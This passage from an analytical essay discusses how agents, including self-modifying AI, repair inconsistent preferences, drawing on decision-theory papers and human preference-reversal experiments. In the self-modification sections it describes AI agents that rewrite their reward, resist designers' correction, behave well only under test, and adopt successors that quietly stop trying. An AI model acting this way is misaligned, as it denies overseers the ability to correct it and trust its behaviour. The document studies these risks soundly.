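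In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect accidents to have a similar influence on AI systems that change themselves. An AI would use its current preferences to decide what to prefer in future, so a small difference in its early thinking could determine which preference eventually prevails. They compare this to people they know who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought at around the age of six, which might not have come back if something had interrupted it. Such recollections are weak evidence about how AI systems would develop, but the company's votes show that the order in which an agent considers its options can determine the outcome.

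Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that AI systems will correct their goals to match what their makers intended. They think an AI would correct its beliefs much more readily than its goals. If it keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments, it has a reason to improve, because accurate predictions help with almost anything it might want. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will notice that this desire leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is good by its own standards.

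This seems right for an agent with one settled goal. An agent with circular preferences, however, can use each preference to justify keeping that preference. If it judges repairs by its preference for onion over pineapple, it will favour those that keep onion above pineapple, and the same is true of its other two preferences. It needs a further preference to choose among these repairs, and it may not have chosen that preference with any care.

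A change can also affect how the agent judges the next change. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, describes drug addiction as a spiral of self-modifications that reinforce one another. Someone takes the first step through foolishness or error and is then unwilling or unable to turn back. Each step may look acceptable to the person taking it because the earlier steps have changed them.

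Some inconsistencies may be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that isn't fond of its impulse towards curiosity. It might replace the impulse with an explicit calculation of how much a piece of information is worth. That would be an improvement by its own standards if the calculation were at least as good as the impulse. But if the calculation undervalued new information, the AI would investigate less and be less likely to discover its mistake. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* suggests that inconsistent preferences might protect an agent from gaming its own internal measures of success. This is only a conjecture, but it gives an agent a reason to find out what a conflict does before removing it.

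### Judging a change by present goals

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to protect its goals, since its future versions will achieve those goals only if they still have them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled an agent that acts on the world at each step and also chooses how it will make its next decision, so it can change itself in any way at any time. They found that whether such an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates its future.

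One of their examples is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum of 1 whatever happens on the board.

Suppose the agent averages a utility of 0.5 per step while it is trying to win, and 0.1 once it stops trying. It discounts the future by multiplying each step's utility by γ = 0.9 for every step it has to wait. The most it can get is therefore 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the change as follows.

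| Kind of agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of making the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It types the command because afterwards it will regard everything as perfect. From then on, it has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores and may be hard to stop.

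The ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but doesn't take into account that changing itself will affect how it plays. It expects to keep winning as many games, so it is indifferent to typing the command that would change it, and might do so by accident. Similarly, a Mars rover that doesn't understand that its computer is part of the world might damage the computer by driving into a rock.

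Only the realistic agent both uses its current utility function and correctly predicts what its changed self would do. It predicts that its changed self would play badly, so it does not use the command.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that begins by choosing optimally does not harm its aims by changing itself, because every later version will also choose optimally by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches. If a proposed version would do worse in some situation that might arise, the agent would expect a worse result from adopting it than from staying as it was, so it would not adopt it. The same reasoning applies to each later version. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that such an agent could do as well as possible by never modifying itself. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good changes.

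This is encouraging for an agent that already has a utility function, but the pizza agent doesn't have one. Judged by its present preferences, each of the three repairs keeps two and violates the third. The theorem doesn't determine which ranking the agent should adopt, and the protection it describes can apply to any of them, so it will preserve a bad choice too.

The theorem also assumes that the rest of the world does not react to the change itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an agent that might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it. The agent can serve its present goals better by giving up some of its freedom to pursue them.

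Everitt and colleagues also define "no harm" by what the agent itself expects to happen. Agents often need to try actions that look inferior to discover that their picture of the world is wrong. This lowers the expected score, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. It may also stop itself from learning new values, and it will resist designers who want to correct its utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent with this incentive will treat the people who set and enforce its goals as another part of its environment to shape. An agent that protects a faulty goal can therefore block the people who might have helped it.

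*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a related problem for agents that can edit how they learn. Such an agent can change what it can represent, how it updates on evidence, or which future edits it will accept. An edit like this may keep short-term performance high while making later corrections less effective. If the agent tests the edit only on its current tasks, it will probably conclude that nothing has gone wrong.

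### How a small error can grow

Real agents do not always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model to ask what happens when a realistic agent is slightly imperfect. They considered four imperfections:

- The agent sometimes chooses an action that is slightly worse than the best one.
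- Its utility function is slightly wrong.
- Its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong.
- It discounts the future too steeply.

They found that only imperfect choice can make the worst-case loss grow exponentially over time. They write ε for the size of the imperfection. An agent with imperfect choice starts with a plan whose expected value is at most ε below the best available. At step t, after it has had the chance to modify itself, the value it expects from then on may have fallen short by as much as

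min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

The loss can't exceed 1/(1−γ), the total value available. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound starts at 0.01, rises to about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and reaches its maximum of 10 by step 67. By then, an agent that began almost perfect may have lost all of that value.

The growth comes from discounting. At step 1, the agent gives a loss at step 67 a weight of 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.00096, so losing all 10 units of value at that point lowers the value it calculates at step 1 by only 0.0096. That is within its margin of error of 0.01, so in a single edit the agent can adopt a successor that will work perfectly for 66 steps and then stop trying.

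If the agent becomes more accurate by reducing ε tenfold, to 0.001, the bound reaches its ceiling only about 22 steps later. Discounting less steeply delays this much more. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound takes about 918 steps to reach its ceiling, which is then 100.

The damage can also be confined to rare cases. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, a warning light comes on after the first step in one case out of a thousand. The agent adopts a successor that behaves perfectly unless the light comes on, and then never earns anything again. The successor loses 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9 units, when that happens, so the expected loss is only 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is also within the margin. An agent that tested the successor a hundred times would probably never see the light.

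The other imperfections don't grow this way because the agent still chooses perfectly by its own standards. If its utility function is wrong, it will keep pursuing the wrong thing, but it won't adopt a successor that pursues that thing less well. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 can lose at most 0.2 units, whether or not it can modify itself. An agent whose beliefs are off by up to one percentage point can lose at most about 1.65. These limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The limit for imperfect choice starts below both but exceeds them by step 50.

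These figures describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself without limit and that nobody can correct it, and they don't claim that every such agent deteriorates this badly. An agent whose errors are random might do much better than one whose errors fall in the most harmful places. If the agent truly cares less about the future, as γ specifies, it has lost only 0.01 by its own standards. The later deterioration is a problem if the agent or its makers introduced discounting only to make planning easier.

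The model also concerns lost value and does not include circular preferences. All its agents have a single utility function and discount consistently over time, so we can't use it to predict how often the pizza agent's repairs will go wrong. But it undermines an assumption the early-repair argument depends on, that a nearly rational agent can be trusted to improve itself nearly as safely as a perfectly rational one. An agent with conflicting preferences is unlikely to choose its successors better than the agents in the model do.

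Knowing about the problem might make an agent more cautious. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether it would, because an agent's reasoning about its own errors would contain errors too.

### Why an agent might wait

An agent that understands these risks could refuse to change itself until it knew how to do so safely. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that most AI systems capable of improving themselves would have good reason to wait. People worry that a more capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and an AI considering creating a more capable version of itself should have the same worry.

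Salib argues that an AI may not avoid the problem by trying to give its successor the same goal, because the goal a system learns can differ from the one its makers used to train it. Suppose that training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and the AI comes to value bending metal into paper clip shapes. It trains a better successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but from the first AI's point of view it is wasting metal that could have been bent.

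Salib supports this with an experiment in which an AI learned to collect keys and open chests in a virtual world. It was rewarded only for opening chests, but its training worlds always had more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Exact copies would avoid this difficulty, but their goals could conflict with the original's. If the AI's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, its copy will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete for metal. Salib thinks such self-referential goals are likely, because training usually has to reward a system for what that system does.

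How long an AI waits before improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and making sure that an improved version shares its goals. Salib thinks they will probably come in that order. Seeing the danger requires only some of the understanding that self-improvement requires, and most people can see it. Building a capable system with the right goals is harder than just building a capable system. An AI that gains the abilities in this order will hold back until it has the third, which may take a long time. An AI that can improve itself before it sees the danger will change itself recklessly for a while and then stop.

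Salib's argument is about increasing capability, and it is weaker when applied to repairs. The pizza agent can move onion below pineapple without making itself cleverer, so doing so doesn't create a rival that could overpower it. If its preferences are on a written list, it can also change one entry and leave the rest alone. But if they are spread across billions of numbers in a neural network, it may have to retrain itself to change one preference, and it can't be sure what else will change. An agent like that has nearly as much reason to fear repairs as increases in capability.

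Waiting is also worse for an incoherent agent, because it keeps losing what it already has until it makes the repair, whereas a coherent agent that postpones an improvement misses out on some gains. Suppose an incoherent agent loses 0.1% of its resources a day, and ten days of testing would cut the chance of a ruinous repair from 5% to 1%. The testing is worthwhile, because the agent would lose about 1% of its resources in that time. If another hundred days would only cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, it should make the repair without more testing, because it would lose almost 10% of its resources by waiting. An agent that loses 1% a day should not even do the first ten days of testing.

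#### Testing, copies and reversible changes

An agent can shorten the wait by testing different repairs on many copies at once and comparing what they choose, while the original keeps working. This works well for faults that show up quickly, such as a new circle, but poorly for a successor that will stop trying after 66 steps. A copy that wants to survive might also behave well only during the test. And the agent has to judge the results by its existing standards, so it may prefer a copy that has kept a flaw it can't recognise.

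Saving the old version helps only if somebody is willing to restore it. In replies on the AI Alignment Forum, posted as petersalib, Salib pointed out that a successor with different goals would not want to change back, because it would want to protect its new goals. The agent might predict such a shift just before it happened and stop, but Salib doubted it could do so unless it could understand and monitor the relevant parts of itself. Salib agreed that some changes, such as a slightly faster processor, are safer than others, but thought the safer ones would generally bring smaller improvements.

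The agent could instead let something that the repair doesn't change decide whether to restore the old version. For example, the original might keep control of the hardware and give the repaired copy access only after a trial period. This is reasonably secure if the copy is no more capable than the original, but the agent can't fully benefit from the repair until the trial is over.

An agent could also build a successor that would accept being changed back. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals that lead an agent to accept updates to them and give it no incentive to preserve or tamper with them. Such a goal also has to make the agent pass on its willingness to be corrected to any agents it has an incentive to create. Otherwise, the first successor might accept correction but build a second one that refused it. An agent that could reliably give its successors such goals would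 need much less certainty before making a repair, because it could undo a mistake.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes an agent that can make small changes on its own but needs its owner's approval for any change to its founding mission. When its owner hasn't set a new goal, the agent may give itself a modest one without asking, as long as the goal fits within its existing goals, requires no new permissions, has a measurable test of success, stays within a limit on time or money, and is reversible. The agent can also use idle time to look for contradictions, so it could fix a conflict between two minor habits overnight. If it found a contradiction in its founding mission, it would have to wait for its owner to decide which half of the mission to give up.

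## How fast repair must be

Inconsistency keeps harming an agent until the agent repairs it, so the agent can't spend unlimited time noticing, testing and waiting. A small illustrative model gives a rough idea of the limit, but nobody has measured its quantities for a real agent with large aims.

### A race between loss and repair

Suppose an agent's resources grow at a rate g while its incoherence drains them at a rate L, where both rates are shares of what it has at the time. Its aims become unachievable if its resources fall below a share m of what it started with. If g is at least as large as L, the resources never shrink, and the drain alone never stops the agent. If L is larger, the agent has

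T = ln(1/m) / (L − g)

to notice the problem and finish the repair. With L = 2% a day, g = 0.5% a day and m = 25%, that is 1.386 ÷ 0.015, or about 92 days. If the agent takes 60 days to notice that anything is wrong, it has 32 days left to fix it.

| Change to the example | Days available |
|---|---|
| No change | 92 |
| The agent loses 4% a day | 40 |
| The agent loses 1% a day | 277 |
| The agent starts with twice as much and needs the same final amount | 139 |
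| The repair itself uses up 10% of the starting resources | 70 |

Each doubling of the agent's initial wealth gives it only 46 more days to repair itself, whereas halving the loss rate gives it 185 more.

The agent also only has to bring L down to g in time, which doesn't require becoming coherent. If it loses 1.6% a day to one inconsistency and 0.4% to a hundred others combined, repairing the first is enough, and so is a patch that stops the 1.6% loss. Omohundro's proviso that some weaknesses take too many resources to remove therefore matters little here, as long as the agent can tell which weaknesses cause the largest losses.

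Growth gives less protection to an agent that competes for something in fixed supply, such as land. If the agent loses 0.4% of its resources a day and grows at 0.5%, it gets slightly richer every day, but a coherent rival that starts with the same amount and loses nothing will pull ahead of it by 0.4% a day. If the agent needs at least a quarter of what the rival has to outbid it occasionally, it has about 347 days to repair itself.

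### One irreversible choice

The model treats losses as a steady drain, but Ulysses would have lost everything in one decision. An agent in his position can be in danger even while its resources are growing.

If the agent has a 1% chance each day of meeting a choice like that, it has a 74% chance of avoiding one for 30 days and a 40% chance of avoiding one for 92 days. Each day of delay carries the same risk, so the agent has no safe period in which to make the repair. An agent that judges how urgent a repair is by how much it has lost so far will leave this kind of inconsistency until last.

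### Repairs that have to start again

The model also assumes that incoherence doesn't slow the repair. That may be wrong for an agent whose parts disagree. In Grace's company with three alternating chief executives, a reorganisation that would settle the priorities might take 20 weeks, and any chief executive who arrived before it was finished could scrap it and start another.

If a repair needs n consecutive steps and the agent has a chance p of staying on task at each one, the average number of steps it takes is

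(1/pⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

To get 20 on-task steps in a row, an agent that stays on task 90% of the time needs about 72 steps on average. An agent that stays on task half the time needs about 2.1 million. At one step a week, the first would take about a year and a half and the second about 40,000 years.

The agent would need far fewer steps if it could save its progress. If an interruption erases only the current step, the repair takes about 22 steps at 90% and 40 at 50%. Even saving after every fifth step reduces the 2.1 million steps to 248. So a badly conflicted agent might still repair itself soon enough if it can divide the work into small parts that its other impulses won't undo. But some changes are hard to divide. A company can't easily keep a new chain of command that is only a third finished, and an agent whose preferences depend on one another may be worse off halfway through a repair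 than before it started.

### What sets the loss rate

An agent's loss rate is the share of its resources that it stakes each day on choices its inconsistency affects, multiplied by its loss per dollar staked. The share depends mostly on the agent's circumstances, and the loss per dollar depends on how badly its preferences or beliefs conflict.

In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) developed ways to measure how inconsistent probabilities are by dividing the loss an opponent can guarantee by the size of the bets that cause it. Doubling the bets doubles the loss but leaves this ratio, the rate of incoherence, unchanged.

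The person who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance is certain to lose 20 cents on a pair of $1 tickets. Dividing that loss by the tickets' combined value of $2 gives a rate of 0.1. Dividing it by the value of the larger ticket, here $1, gives 0.2. Schervish and colleagues also consider dividing by the most that one side could lose on each bet, which gives figures as high as 0.5 for the same two opinions.

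The versions that divide by the most the buyer can lose give an odd result. Someone who will pay $1.01 for a $1 note and someone who will pay $2 for it both score 1, because each is certain to lose that maximum. Only the versions that divide by the size of the bet treat the second buyer as worse. Other measures use the distance from a person's beliefs to the nearest coherent set. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares both approaches and recommends one measure of each kind. Distance is a more natural measure of how much there is to repair, while the betting measures are closer to what the agent stands to lose.

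These figures don't measure daily losses, which depend on how much and how often the agent bets. If the person with the weather tickets buys tickets worth 5% of their wealth every day, they lose 0.5% of it daily, which the agent in the model could just about sustain. If they never bet on the weather, they lose nothing this way. The opponent also has to choose the right stakes to guarantee a loss. If the person had bought a ticket paying $1.50 for rain and one paying $1 for dry weather at the same odds, they would have paid $1.50 in total and got all of it back if it rained.

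Schervish and colleagues apply their measure to a habit of many statisticians, who accept the same 5% risk of rejecting a true hypothesis however precise their data are. In one example, this amounts to treating the hypothesis as 76% likely before seeing precise data and 67% likely before seeing noisier data, even though the hypothesis is the same. An opponent who could trade on the difference could guarantee a gain of about 8% of what the statistician had at risk. But statisticians don't bet on their tests, so they can keep the habit for a career without losing money to such an opponent.

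### What people lose

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimates how much money a trader could extract from ordinary shoppers. In an invented example, cereal costs $3 a box and eggs cost $2 a carton, and the next month the prices are swapped. A household buys six boxes of cereal and one carton of eggs in the first month, then one box of cereal and six cartons of eggs in the second. It spends $20 each month, though the other month's basket would have cost $15. A trader who bought each basket in the month it cost $15 and sold it to the household in the month it cost $20 would make $10 on the household's $40 of spending, which is a money-pump index of 25%.

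Echenique and colleagues calculated the index from two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households in a city in the American Midwest. They found that 396 of the households were inconsistent at some point. The index averaged about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of $213 a month.

The index covers only the periods whose purchases conflict, so it doesn't mean that the households were losing 6% a month. The median household had two conflicts among 325 pairs of four-week periods. A trader who exploited both would have made roughly $51 in two years, just under 1% of the food bill, but Echenique and colleagues describe this trader as fictional. They also couldn't rule out that the conflicts came from errors in the price data, which left out coupon discounts.

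They compare their index with an older one by the economist Afriat, which measures how much leeway it would take to break an inconsistent cycle at its weakest link. An inconsistency can score high on one index and low on the other. For example, the pizza agent might pay $1 to swap mushroom for pineapple but only a hundredth of a cent for each of the other two swaps. A seller could then take about $1 from it every round, yet the agent could end this by reversing a preference that is worth a hundredth of a cent to it. An agent can therefore lose a lot of money through an inconsistency that it would give up almost nothing to remove.

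An agent with many inconsistencies may still have trouble finding the expensive ones. There are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles among 26 shopping periods, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. In a comment on Echenique and colleagues' paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that calculating a household's mean or median index is computationally hard. Checking whether a household is inconsistent at all is much easier.

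#### Evidence that the costs are small

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. They searched for work on money pumps and circular preferences and found 107 articles, none of which described anyone being repeatedly exploited in this way. A second search found 1,036 articles on preferences that depend on how people are asked about them. Only four tested whether the inconsistency cost people money, and participants in those experiments generally learned to limit their losses. Arkes and colleagues then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples they had missed. Only one of the ten suggestions they received deserved a closer look, and it didn't test whether the mistakes would survive repeated exploitation.

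They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for harm isn't evidence that incoherence is harmless. Many researchers apparently thought the harm too obvious to need testing. Others may have tested for it, found none, and been unable to publish.

Arkes and colleagues also argue that inconsistency can benefit an agent. At some levels of stored energy, a foraging animal may do best by choosing feeding place A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is a good objection to judging an agent by its choices alone, but it is less relevant to self-defeat, because the animal's choices serve one steady aim, survival. They also cite a study by Berg, Eckel and Johnson that is harder to dismiss. It tested more than 800 people on 72 problems, and those who were inconsistent over time and violated expected utility theory earned more on average than those who didn't.

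Some evidence points the other way. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues had 1,182 Dutch adults decide 25 times how to divide points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. They scored each person by how closely their choices fit some utility function. Among people who managed their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after controlling for income, education and occupation.

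This is a correlation, and the score may partly measure care or skill with numbers. But even if inconsistency caused the whole 17% gap, and the gap built up evenly over thirty years, the loss would be about half a percent a year, whereas the agent in the model loses 2% a day. People with ordinary incomes can sustain such a slow loss indefinitely. Most human inconsistency therefore seems to cause only small losses in the settings researchers have studied. How far this applies to other agents depends on why the losses are small.

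### Who would exploit the agent

People may lose little from their mistakes because sellers compete for their business. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who would pay $10 million for an apple because they think eating it will save their life. The mistake costs them nothing, because a competitive market sells apples to everyone at the same price. If they thought that only one farm's apples would work, and the farmer knew it, the farmer could charge them up to $10 million.

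Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. This holds even for consumers who have time-inconsistent preferences and are wrong about their own future behaviour. The proof assumes that a consumer's satisfaction on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on another.

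Laibson illustrates the result with a consumer who has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. The consumer gives every later day half the weight of the present day and doesn't realise they will do the same tomorrow.

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first day's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second day's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

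On the first day, the consumer wants to consume equal amounts on the two later days, but on the second day they want to consume more that day. A trader with no competitors charges for meeting each preference, so the consumer ends up with less on every day and about 6% less in total. If traders compete, they offer better prices until they can take nothing from the consumer. A consumer who could predict their own behaviour would lose nothing, even to the single trader.

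#### Limits of the market's protection

A consumer can keep all their resources and still defeat their own plans. If Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, trading in a competitive market again leads to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, but on each of the three days the consumer would have preferred the original amounts. Because the loss rate is zero, the problem would not show up in the race model.

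Real markets also have gaps and trading costs. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that these costs make exploitation plausible again, but only for people who mispredict their own behaviour. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* describes borrowers who take on too much debt because they make this mistake, even though lenders compete.

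Competition also gives people little reason to tell the agent what is wrong with it. In Laibson's example, a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half the customers carelessly run up $90 in fees that cost the bank nothing. Competition pushes the basic price down to $55, so careless customers pay $145. A rival bank could advertise the hidden fees and offer an account without them for $100. But a customer who learned about the fees would do better to stay with the first bank and avoid them, paying $55 and going to a little trouble, so the rival gains no customers by educating them. An agent in such a market may lose money slowly for a long time before anyone points out the reason.

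#### Exploiting a very capable agent

It isn't obvious who would run a money pump on an agent much more capable than the people around it. Anyone who tried would have to know which trades it would accept and offer them in the right order without making it suspicious. Its makers might manage this if they could test copies of it in private, but most other people probably couldn't.

Equally capable AI systems are more likely to succeed. *Safety in Markets* suggests that if many of them compete for the agent's trade, they will bid away most of what each could have taken. The agent is in more danger if a single rival controls something the agent needs. It is also in danger from a rival that mainly wants it to fail. Such a rival would accept losses on the trades, so profit-seeking traders might not drive it out.

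But the agent can waste its resources even without a rival. If Grace's company spends 60 days of every hundred building up a textile business and 40 days dismantling it at the same speed, it makes only 20 days' worth of progress. In the model, this kind of waste would cut an agent's growth rate from 0.5% a day to 0.1%. A drain of 0.2% a day, which the agent could easily have withstood before, would then shrink its resources, though they would take almost four years to fall to a quarter of their starting level. For a very capable agent, this waste is probably a bigger problem than money pumps, because it doesn't depend on anyone being clever enough to exploit the agent.

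### Why ambition cuts both ways

A longer project usually makes repair more worthwhile. An agent that loses $10 a day shouldn't pay $1,000 for a repair if its project ends in a month, because it would save only $300. If the project lasts ten years, the same repair saves $36,500.

A longer project also gives the inconsistency more chances to do damage. The table below shows an agent's chance of completing a plan if each step has a 1% chance of a conflict that would ruin the plan.

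| Steps in the plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, the agent would have to reduce ruinous conflicts to about one in 1,440 steps. These figures assume that every conflict is fatal. If the agent can repeat a step that goes wrong, the long plan takes about 1,010 attempts instead of 1,000, and the inconsistency hardly matters. Ambition is therefore most dangerous when the agent's plans contain many irreversible steps.

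An agent that understood these odds would have a strong reason to remove the conflict before starting. Doing so would raise its chance of completing the 1,000 steps from almost nothing to near certainty, whereas an agent with a ten-step plan would gain only ten percentage points. If the agent with the 1,000-step plan waited until step 20 to repair itself, it would have an 82% chance of getting that far. If it waited until step 100, the chance would be 37%. But nine out of ten agents with this fault would complete a ten-step plan, and they might conclude that they were ready for a longer one.

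#### Long horizons and unfinished work

Some inconsistencies do less harm over a longer horizon. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) modelled consumers who give extra weight to the present and underestimate how much they will do so later. Firms offer them contracts that let them put off cutting their spending. Each period the consumers expect to make the cut in the next one, then postpone it again. Their spending therefore stays on a sensible path until the last period, when they have to pay. The more periods there are, the less the last one matters, so the inefficiency shrinks towards zero.

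This result depends on consumers dealing with one firm at a time and on firms knowing how strongly the consumers favour the present. It also fails when the contract is about effort instead of spending. The agent then keeps putting off part of the work, and the inefficiency remains however long the contract lasts. Repairing one's preferences is presumably more like effort than spending, so a long life may not help an agent that keeps postponing the repair.

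People may procrastinate more over important goals than over unimportant ones, as O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in *Choice and Procrastination* (2000). People plan to do whichever task has the best long-run result, but whether they do it today depends on how the immediate effort compares with what they would lose by waiting a little longer. More important goals lead to more ambitious plans, which tend to take more effort to begin.

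An invented example shows how this could delay a repair. An agent can make either a quick fix that takes 4 units of effort and saves 1 unit a day or a thorough repair that takes 30 units and saves 2 a day, but not both. It gives all effort and savings after today 90% of their full weight, and it wrongly expects to stop discounting them tomorrow.

Putting off the thorough repair by a day makes the effort feel like 27 units instead of 30. That saves 3 units and loses 1.8, so the agent waits. Putting off the quick fix saves 0.4 and loses 0.9, so if that were the only option, the agent would do it immediately. On a 20-day project, the quick fix is better overall, and the agent makes it on the first day. On a 1,000-day project, the thorough repair is far better, so the agent plans to make it tomorrow. It makes the same plan every day until 27 days remain, when it gives up on the thorough repair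 and makes the quick fix.

O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that this requires a bias towards the present, some naivety about that bias and a choice of tasks. If any one is missing, making the goals more important makes the person more likely to act. They likewise found in *Doing It Now or Later* that when a task's drawbacks come before its benefits, a small bias can severely harm only people who don't foresee it. If the agent with the 1,000-day project knew that it would keep putting off the thorough repair for the same reason, it would make that repair today or tomorrow, because a two-day delay would lose it 3.6 units and save it only 3.

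## How fast people correct inconsistent choices

People have large plans and inconsistent preferences, and experimenters have documented these inconsistencies since the 1950s. Some experiments also gave participants a chance to correct themselves, so we have a few real repair times to compare with the invented ones. Some people became consistent after losing money once or twice, while others kept their choices even after reading an argument against them.

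### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Most experiments on correction after a loss use pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

When a safe bet and a long shot are both worth about $3.85 on average, many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Economists call this a preference reversal, and Braga (2003) reviews the research in *Preference Reversal*. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted the pattern after noticing that people's choices between bets mostly followed the chance of winning, while their prices mostly followed the size of the prize. When they tested this with real payoffs, 32% of responses fitted the pattern and only 5% fitted the opposite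 one, so random slips probably weren't the main cause. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They suspected that people answered carelessly because nothing was at stake. But even when they paid people according to their decisions, 70% of those who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher.

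A trader can turn a reversal into a money pump. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3, but would rather play the safe bet. The trader sells them the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3. The person ends up with neither bet and has lost $2.

### Correction after a loss

In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran this money pump on real participants. Each participant started with $7, chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets. The experimenters then took them through one cycle of trades for every pair in which they had reversed, and gave them the whole set of tasks again. A comparison group did the tasks twice without the money pump. Braga gives the averages:

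| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, with the money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Reversals per person, without it | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Price gap per reversal, with the money pump | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Price gap per reversal, without it | $4.79 | $3.41 |

After one experience of the pump, participants made about a third fewer reversals, while the comparison group made about a tenth fewer. The pumped participants were still inconsistent on about 1.6 of the six pairs, but the price gaps had narrowed too, so the remaining inconsistencies cost less. Multiplying the average number of reversals by the average price gap gives a loss of roughly $7.90 per person in the first run and $2.80 in the second. That would be a big improvement for an agent that only needs to get its losses below its growth. Practice probably explains some of the improvement, since the same calculation for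 the comparison group shows a drop of over a third.

Participants knew from the start that the experimenters could make any trade that matched their answers. Knowing this didn't reduce the number of reversals in the first run, so they apparently didn't foresee the money pump.

Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) showed 83 people one pair of bets at a time and asked which bet they preferred and what price they put on each. Anyone who gave inconsistent answers lost money to a money pump and had to answer again about the same pair until their answers were consistent. On the first pair, 29 people gave inconsistent answers, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses to become consistent.

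People seem to have applied what they learned to new bets. On the third pair, only one of the 40 people who had lost money on at least one of the first two pairs reversed again, compared with six of the 43 who had never lost money.

This correction is very fast, but Chu and Chu made it unusually easy. As Braga points out, their participants never played the bets, so it didn't matter to them which bet they really preferred. Any consistent set of answers would stop the losses.

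Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether people stay consistent when inconsistency costs them nothing. People who had lost money through preference reversals in a market-like setting also became more consistent in hypothetical choices, including gambles with environmental prizes such as a chance of seeing a grizzly bear. They stopped reversing mainly by lowering the price they put on the long-shot gamble.

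### Trading without a money pump

In ordinary markets, people rarely lose money this plainly because of inconsistent choices. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, argue that outside the laboratory people meet obvious money pumps only in confidence tricks. They think people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, more than by making their preferences consistent.

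One experiment tested whether ordinary trading would correct reversals without a money pump. In groups of five or seven, 175 students bought and sold a safe bet and a long shot in six-round auctions. After every round they learned the price and whether they had traded. At the end they chose between the two bets. Six rounds of trading did not reduce the number of inconsistent students. Judged by their selling prices, 59 of the 175 were inconsistent in the first round and 61 in the sixth. Judged by their buying prices, the number went from 49 to 53.

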